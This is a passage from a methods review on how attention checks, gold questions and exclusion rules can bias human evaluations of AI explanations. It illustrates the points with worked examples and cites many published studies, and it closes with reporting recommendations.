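Truss and colleagues had planned to use the full samples and treat the stricter ones as a test of robustness. The results held in the stricter samples, but they also raise doubts about the checks. If the 53 people who failed in the main sample had ignored the text, the gain in understanding for the full sample would have been about 0.22. It was 0.35, which implies a gain of about 0.32 among those who failed. Either the checks caught many people who were paying attention, or careless readers still give higher ratings when a chart comes with a paragraph of text.

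Other comparisons also found small changes. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of charts, found no meaningful differences in two of its three experiments. In the third, filtering changed whether the intervals for three estimates excluded zero, but the average shifts were below 2.5%. In *SCOOTER* (2025), where people judged images altered to fool AI models, lowering the pass mark of a comprehension check from five out of six to four out of six made no significant difference. However, this added only seven people to a sample of 61, so it was unlikely to change the results much.

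*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an extreme case. Participants made decisions with the help of an AI's suggestions, and one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had passed an earlier check in the questionnaire, 87% failed this one, but they still did the task about as well as people in a lab. Many skipped the explanations and worked from the data instead, spending less than five seconds on the explanations in 45% of cases.

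The researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether people read the explanations. Most didn't, and excluding these participants would have hidden that. If the same people had been hired to rate the explanations, their ratings would have been worthless.

The rejected trials that Zimmermann and colleagues released from their 2023 vision study allow a more direct test. Each trial has a correct answer, so anyone can calculate the rejected participants' accuracy. People who passed were right about 80% of the time with natural example images. Of all trials, 35% broke a rule other than the ban on repeat participation. If the answers on those trials were pure guesses, including them would lower accuracy to about 70%. A smaller drop would mean that the rules had removed many people who were doing the task properly.

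### Raising agreement by selection

Researchers can also raise agreement by removing the explanations that people disagreed about. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) reasonably excluded participants who failed more than one check or gave every explanation the same score. It also dropped explanations whose quality scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, including some that one person had rated 1 and another 5.

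*From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) filtered nine assessors' ratings of language-model output. The researchers raised the minimum agreement an item needed until alpha reached 0.70, which left 1,233 of 2,277 ratings. The filter removed 57% of the "fair" ratings but only 42% of the "good" and 37% of the "poor" ones, so the remaining items were more clear-cut than the original ones.

If a researcher discards the items on which raters disagreed, the agreement figure for the remaining items is little evidence of how well the raters did their job. For example, three people who click at random on 100 yes/no items will all give the same answer on about 25 of them. If the researcher keeps only those 25, kappa is a perfect 1.

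Dropping people for disagreeing has a similar effect. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) scored each crowd worker's competence with a statistical model, filtered the annotations and recalculated alpha, repeating this for each batch until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Some of the people removed were probably careless, but a procedure that continues until alpha is high enough will report a high alpha. Gold questions avoid this circularity because the researcher sets the answers in advance. That makes the rise in kappa that Jang and colleagues saw more convincing, even without a control group.

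### Agreement is not correctness

Raters can agree with each other and all be wrong. For example, if they all judge the model's label instead of its explanation, kappa could be close to 1, but the scores would measure the model's labeling accuracy.

Careful raters can also disagree without being wrong. If every explanation in a study appeals to 70% of careful people, kappa is 0, even though the average score is exactly right.

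Researchers can't easily decide whether to keep an annotator who passes the checks but disagrees with everyone else. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech, one annotator passed the instructed checks in a qualification test but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on one question. The researchers excluded this person. They may have been right, since someone can pass instructed checks and still misunderstand the question. But the low kappa alone doesn't show whether the person misread the question or had an unusual view of the comments. Asking the person to explain a few answers might have shown which it was.

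Pressure to conform can raise agreement too. In their experiment on stories, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warned workers that they would reject answers "unusually different from other survey respondents". A worker who takes the warning seriously has a reason to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own.

Where experts can settle the question, comparing raters with them is a more direct test of correctness. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how language models judge one another's output, had a separate team of experts rate a subset of the items three times and compared the ordinary annotators' ratings with theirs. Gold questions can also test correctness, but only if the researcher keeps some out of the filtering. A rater who clicks at random but passes a filter requiring four correct answers out of five will have scored at least 80% on those questions, but would get only about half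 of new gold questions right.

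## How filtering can bias the result

Every filter removes some careful raters along with the careless ones. If those careful raters would have judged the explanations differently from the raters who stay, removing them changes the result.

### Gold questions that test taste

Suppose half of careful raters accept restatements such as "The person is bowling, not napping", and half reject them. A study has 100 explanations: 20 that everyone accepts, 20 that everyone rejects, and 60 restatements. The researcher uses the bowling explanation as a gold question and drops every rater whose answer differs from the gold answer.

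| Answer the researcher marks as correct | Average approval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone stays) | 50% | 0.40 |
| Yes | 80% | 1 |
| No | 20% | 1 |

All the raters in this example are careful, but the researcher's choice of answer to one gold question determines whether the reported approval rate is 80% or 20%, with perfect agreement either way. Real raters are less consistent, so the effect would be smaller. Even so, a rise in kappa after filtering is a good sign only if careful people don't dispute the gold answers.

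*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) discusses a check of this kind from a survey experiment about nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory would be 90% effective and that a conventional strike would be either 90%, 70% or 45% effective. They were then asked whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. For 90% against 70%, the original researchers counted "moderately" as correct and dropped participants who chose another answer. But someone who read the article closely could still consider 20 points a big difference and answer "much more".

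The original study reported that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as its advantage over a conventional strike grew. Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded no one. Support was nearly the same whether the conventional strike was 70% or 45% effective, so the original study's exclusions accounted for part of the steady rise.

To avoid this bias, researchers should use only gold questions with indisputable answers. They should pilot the questions with some people from outside the research group, because close colleagues may share the researchers' idea of what counts as a reason. They can also recalculate the result with each gold question left out in turn. If leaving out one question changes the scores a lot, that question may be filtering raters by opinion.

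### Exclusion after raters have seen different explanations

Many studies compare two explanation methods by randomly assigning each person to one of them. The two groups start out alike but may not stay alike if the study excludes people who fail a check after they start reading the explanations.

Suppose people use the explanations to predict what a model will do. Half of them are able and get 80% of the predictions right, and the other half get 60% right. Methods A and B are equally good, but B's explanations are long and tiring. Of the less able people, 10% fail the checks under method A and 60% fail under method B. All the able people pass. For every 100 people assigned to each method, the results are:

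| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Able people kept | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Less able people kept | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Average score, everyone | 70% | 70% |
| Average score, people kept | 70.5% | 74.3% |

Method B looks almost four points better because it tired out more of the people who would have scored badly, and the filter removed them. Recruiting more people makes the problem worse, because the false difference stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks. With 200 people per method and 20 predictions each, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors, which most papers would report as significant.

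Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) give the general argument in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*. Random assignment balances the groups on every trait, including unmeasured ones. Anything researchers measure after treatment may depend on the treatment, so selecting people by it can undo the balance. The resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 had selected on or controlled for a variable measured after treatment, and about a quarter had dropped participants based on one.

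In an experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers read a short biography of a state judge, and some also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who thought the judge's politics were close to their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made her seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were themselves more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. Selecting people by an attention check given after the treatment can cause the same bias as selecting them by perceived politics did here.

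*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* describes two ways that excluding raters can bias even a randomized experiment. First, some trait may affect both attention and the outcome, as ability does in the example above. Second, the outcome may affect attention. A rater who finds the explanations useless may stop reading and fail the next check, and filtering then removes the ratings of those most critical of the method.

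Filtering can bias the result even when failure rates are similar across conditions. In the nuclear weapons replication, 6.4% of participants failed the check in one condition and 7.5% in another, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first condition and 63.7% in the second. Aronow and colleagues also give a small mathematical counterexample. In a version adapted to explanations, one third of raters approve everything and fail the checks only under method A, another third reject everything and fail only under method B, and the rest reject everything and always pass. Both methods keep two thirds of their raters and have a true approval rate of 33%, but after filtering, the approval rate is 0% for A and 50% for B.

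Comparing the age, sex or education of the people who remain in each group can reveal an imbalance. Even if these match, the groups may differ in something the researchers didn't measure.

Exclusions were uneven in *Moral echoes*, a study of responses to music. Participants read moral, immoral and neutral descriptions, each with an attention check, and the researchers removed responses to a description from anyone who failed its check. Out of 1,200 responses, they removed 6 to moral descriptions, 45 to immoral ones and 17 to neutral ones. The paper calls this a minimal loss of 5.7% and notes that its statistical models can handle groups of unequal size. But if each kind of description had 400 responses, the loss was 1.5% for moral descriptions and 11% for immoral ones, and handling unequal groups doesn't establish whether the missing responses were typical. The same people responded to all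 three kinds of description, which probably limits the bias.

### What keeping everyone costs

Analyzing everyone avoids this bias. But as Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) point out in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, people who aren't reading pull the measured effect toward zero, so researchers may conclude that a good idea failed.

The loss may be modest in practice. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) compared results with and without exclusions in 66 data collections with about 194,000 respondents, of whom 40% failed a check. The average effect was 0.05 for everyone, 0.06 for those who passed and 0.02 for those who failed. Of the 66 effects, 57 were significant both before and after filtering, although two gained significance and two lost it. Among those who failed, 22 effects were significant in the expected direction,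 so they can't all have been ignoring the experiment.

The gap in effect size between people who passed a check and people who failed it depended heavily on the type of check. It was largest, at 0.08, for questions about what the experiment had just told people. It was 0.04 for plain instructed checks and zero for trap questions, which hide an instruction in a long paragraph. But all the checks came after the experiment, so these gaps may be biased. The risk is greatest for questions about the experimental material, because people in different conditions had different things to remember. Among people who failed, five effects were significant in the wrong direction, when chance alone would produce one or two.

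When a study compares explanation methods, keeping every rater is usually a safer mistake than excluding some late. Raters who ignore the explanations can only hide a real difference between methods, while late exclusions can create or reverse one. The exception is a study meant to show that the methods don't differ.

### Checking people before the explanations differ

Researchers can avoid most of this dilemma by giving the checks before they assign people to methods. Montgomery and colleagues recommend this, as do Aronow and colleagues, and Kane and colleagues developed a version for survey experiments. Everyone reads the same passage of about 140 words, on a subject such as voter registration, and answers a factual question about it before being randomly assigned to a condition. Effects were larger among people who answered correctly. Adding the passage did not noticeably change the results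 in the studies that tested this.

Participants could first rate the same six gold explanations, none of them from the methods under test. Since nobody has seen method A or B yet, neither can affect who passes. The researchers can then report results for all participants alongside results for those who passed. The checks should come immediately before the main task because people can pass and then stop reading. Later checks can still measure how attention changed, but the main comparison shouldn't depend on them.

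Another option is to mix explanations from both methods in every batch. Discarding a batch then removes the same number of ratings from each method. This suits yes/no ratings but works less well when raters use explanations to predict a model's behavior, because what they learn from one method's explanations may help them with the other's. Mixing also doesn't help if researchers discard individual answers rather than whole batches, since raters may leave more blanks for one method's explanations.

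Researchers who have already used late checks can do more than report the filtered scores. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends controlling for variables that affect both attention and the outcome. In the example with methods A and B, comparing people of the same ability level gives the correct difference of zero. But this works only if the researchers measured ability, preferably before people saw the explanations.

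Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate a range for the true difference among people who would pass under either method. Of the 95 people kept under method A, at most 30 would have failed under method B, because only 30 in 100 failed there. The researcher removes the 30 highest scorers from A's group to get the lowest possible average, then removes the 30 lowest scorers instead to get the highest. For method B, the researcher does the same with five people. If everyone scores exactly 80% or 60%, B could be anywhere from 1.5 points worse than A to 9.2 points better. Real scores vary more, so the range would usually be wider. In the nuclear weapons replication, the ranges for the conditions overlapped, and Aronow and colleagues called them largely uninformative.

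### Choosing the pass mark after seeing the data

A researcher who can try several pass marks has several chances to find a significant result. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the researcher compares them using five pass marks that keep 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the raters. Even if passing has nothing to do with how people rate, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is about 14%. This can happen to honest researchers, because a pass mark seems sensible when it gives a sensible result.

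The usual protection is preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. But a preregistered rule can turn out to be a bad one, as it did in *Causal Support*, a visualization study by Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021). Participants looked at data on a medical treatment and divided 100 votes between the possibility that it prevented a disease and the possibility that it had no effect. Two of the 18 trials were checks, one with the strongest evidence for each possibility. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the more likely possibility fewer than 50 votes on either check.

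That rule would have excluded 48% of the sample. The researchers used only the easier check, which excluded 26% and left 408 of 548 people. In a second experiment with four possibilities, they lowered the pass mark on a single check from 25 votes to 20. This reduced the exclusion rate from 39% to 26%, keeping about 90 more of the 703 participants.

Kale and colleagues disclosed both changes, and a looser rule seems reasonable when half the sample fails. But the checks tested how well people weigh the evidence in a display, which is the same skill the study measured. A stricter rule would have kept better chart readers and probably made everyone look better at the task. Because the main finding was that people responded too weakly to the evidence, reporting the results under both rules would have been useful. The experiments also assigned each person to one of five displays, including one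 that hid the relevant pattern until the participant clicked. People with that display may have failed the checks more often, but the paper reports exclusions only for the whole sample.

*VizNet* (Hu, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2019), another visualization study, did test a second pass mark. Each participant answered 96 questions about charts and 12 gold questions about what the charts displayed. Participants had to get all 12 gold questions right, which many careful people would fail to do. After this and other exclusions, 624 of 1,342 recruits remained. Lowering the pass mark to 80%, or ten out of twelve, did not significantly change the results. This is good evidence that the findings didn't depend on the strict rule, but it also suggests that the researchers could have kept more of their data.

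They also excluded people who got 60% or more of the real questions wrong. Each question had two options, and only about 3% of people clicking at random would do that badly, so the rule probably removed few random clickers. In general, researchers should still avoid excluding people for low scores on the real questions, because this raises the average score whether or not those people were careless.

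A pilot on the same platform would usually show if a rule would exclude half the sample. The plan can also include a fallback, such as using only the easier check if more than 30% of people fail. If the researchers still have to change the rule, they should also report the results under the original rule.

Filtering can also bias the result if researchers do it only when the unfiltered result is unfavorable. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the study began. The researchers planned to analyze the results without people who failed the checks only if the original findings did not replicate. They were honest in labeling this analysis exploratory, but it gives the hypothesis a second chance after a failure without putting a success through the same test. It would be fairer to run both analyses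 whatever the outcome.

### Who is missing

*Attention by design (2017)* reports that attention checks removed more than 70% of participants in some samples. When losses are that large, the remaining participants may have little in common with the explanations' intended users.

Suppose 20% of those users read English as a second language. Method A produces elaborate explanations, which satisfy 70% of native speakers and 40% of second-language readers. Method B produces plain explanations, which satisfy 66% of both groups. Across all users, B scores 66% and A scores 64%. If the checks remove half of the second-language readers and nobody else, A's score rises to 66.7%, which is higher than B's. This happens even if the checks come before the explanations and remove the same share of second-language readers from the raters of each method. Early checks make the comparison fair among raters who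 pass, but those raters may not represent the people the researchers care about.

Filtering can also easily exclude disabled people. Hu and colleagues screened participants for color blindness, which makes sense in an experiment on how people read colored charts. In a study of explanations that use colored highlights, the same screening would hide that some users can't see the highlights.

*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who failed attention checks with 919 who met every criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. Random clicking may explain some of the difference, because it produces higher symptom scores than most people have. But the checks allowed several attempts and told people when they were wrong, so some of the 33 may also have been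 trying and found it hard to concentrate.

Kane and colleagues found that age and race were modestly related to passing their checks, while party and political interest showed no consistent relationship. Time limits can exclude slow readers, many of whom may be older or use a screen reader. Minimum times can also exclude attentive people, because treating fast responses as inattentive is likely to misclassify fast readers (Rettig and Blom, 2024).

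Researchers can reduce these losses by writing the checks in plain language, making the form work with a screen reader and setting generous time limits. They can also ask about language and disability before the task, with the option not to answer, and report how many people in each group failed. If the remaining second-language readers are typical of those who left, researchers can give their ratings more weight, so that the group again counts for 20% of the result. If only a few remain, it is better to recruit more.

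### What to report

A paper that filters its raters should report:

- the wording of every check, its intended answer, and how careful people answered it in the pilot
- the pass mark, when the researchers chose it, and any later change
- all the exclusion rules, in the order in which the researchers applied them
- how many people or ratings each rule removed under each explanation method
- the main result with and without the exclusions

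Missing counts make later research harder. Aronow and colleagues could not calculate their ranges for the original nuclear weapons study, because it didn't report how many people it had dropped. Hu and colleagues couldn't tell whether their own losses were unusual, because the study they were replicating gave no dropout rate. Lundmark and colleagues had 100 data collections but could use only 66, because one laboratory had deleted the responses of everyone who failed.

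Exclusions need to be counted separately for each method. *Moral echoes* has a table of exclusions by condition, which shows that immoral descriptions lost more than seven times as many responses as moral ones, a difference that the total of 68 would not show.

If the results with and without exclusions disagree, the paper should give both equal prominence and state which one the researchers had planned as the main result. When checks come late, the result that includes all raters is better for comparing methods.
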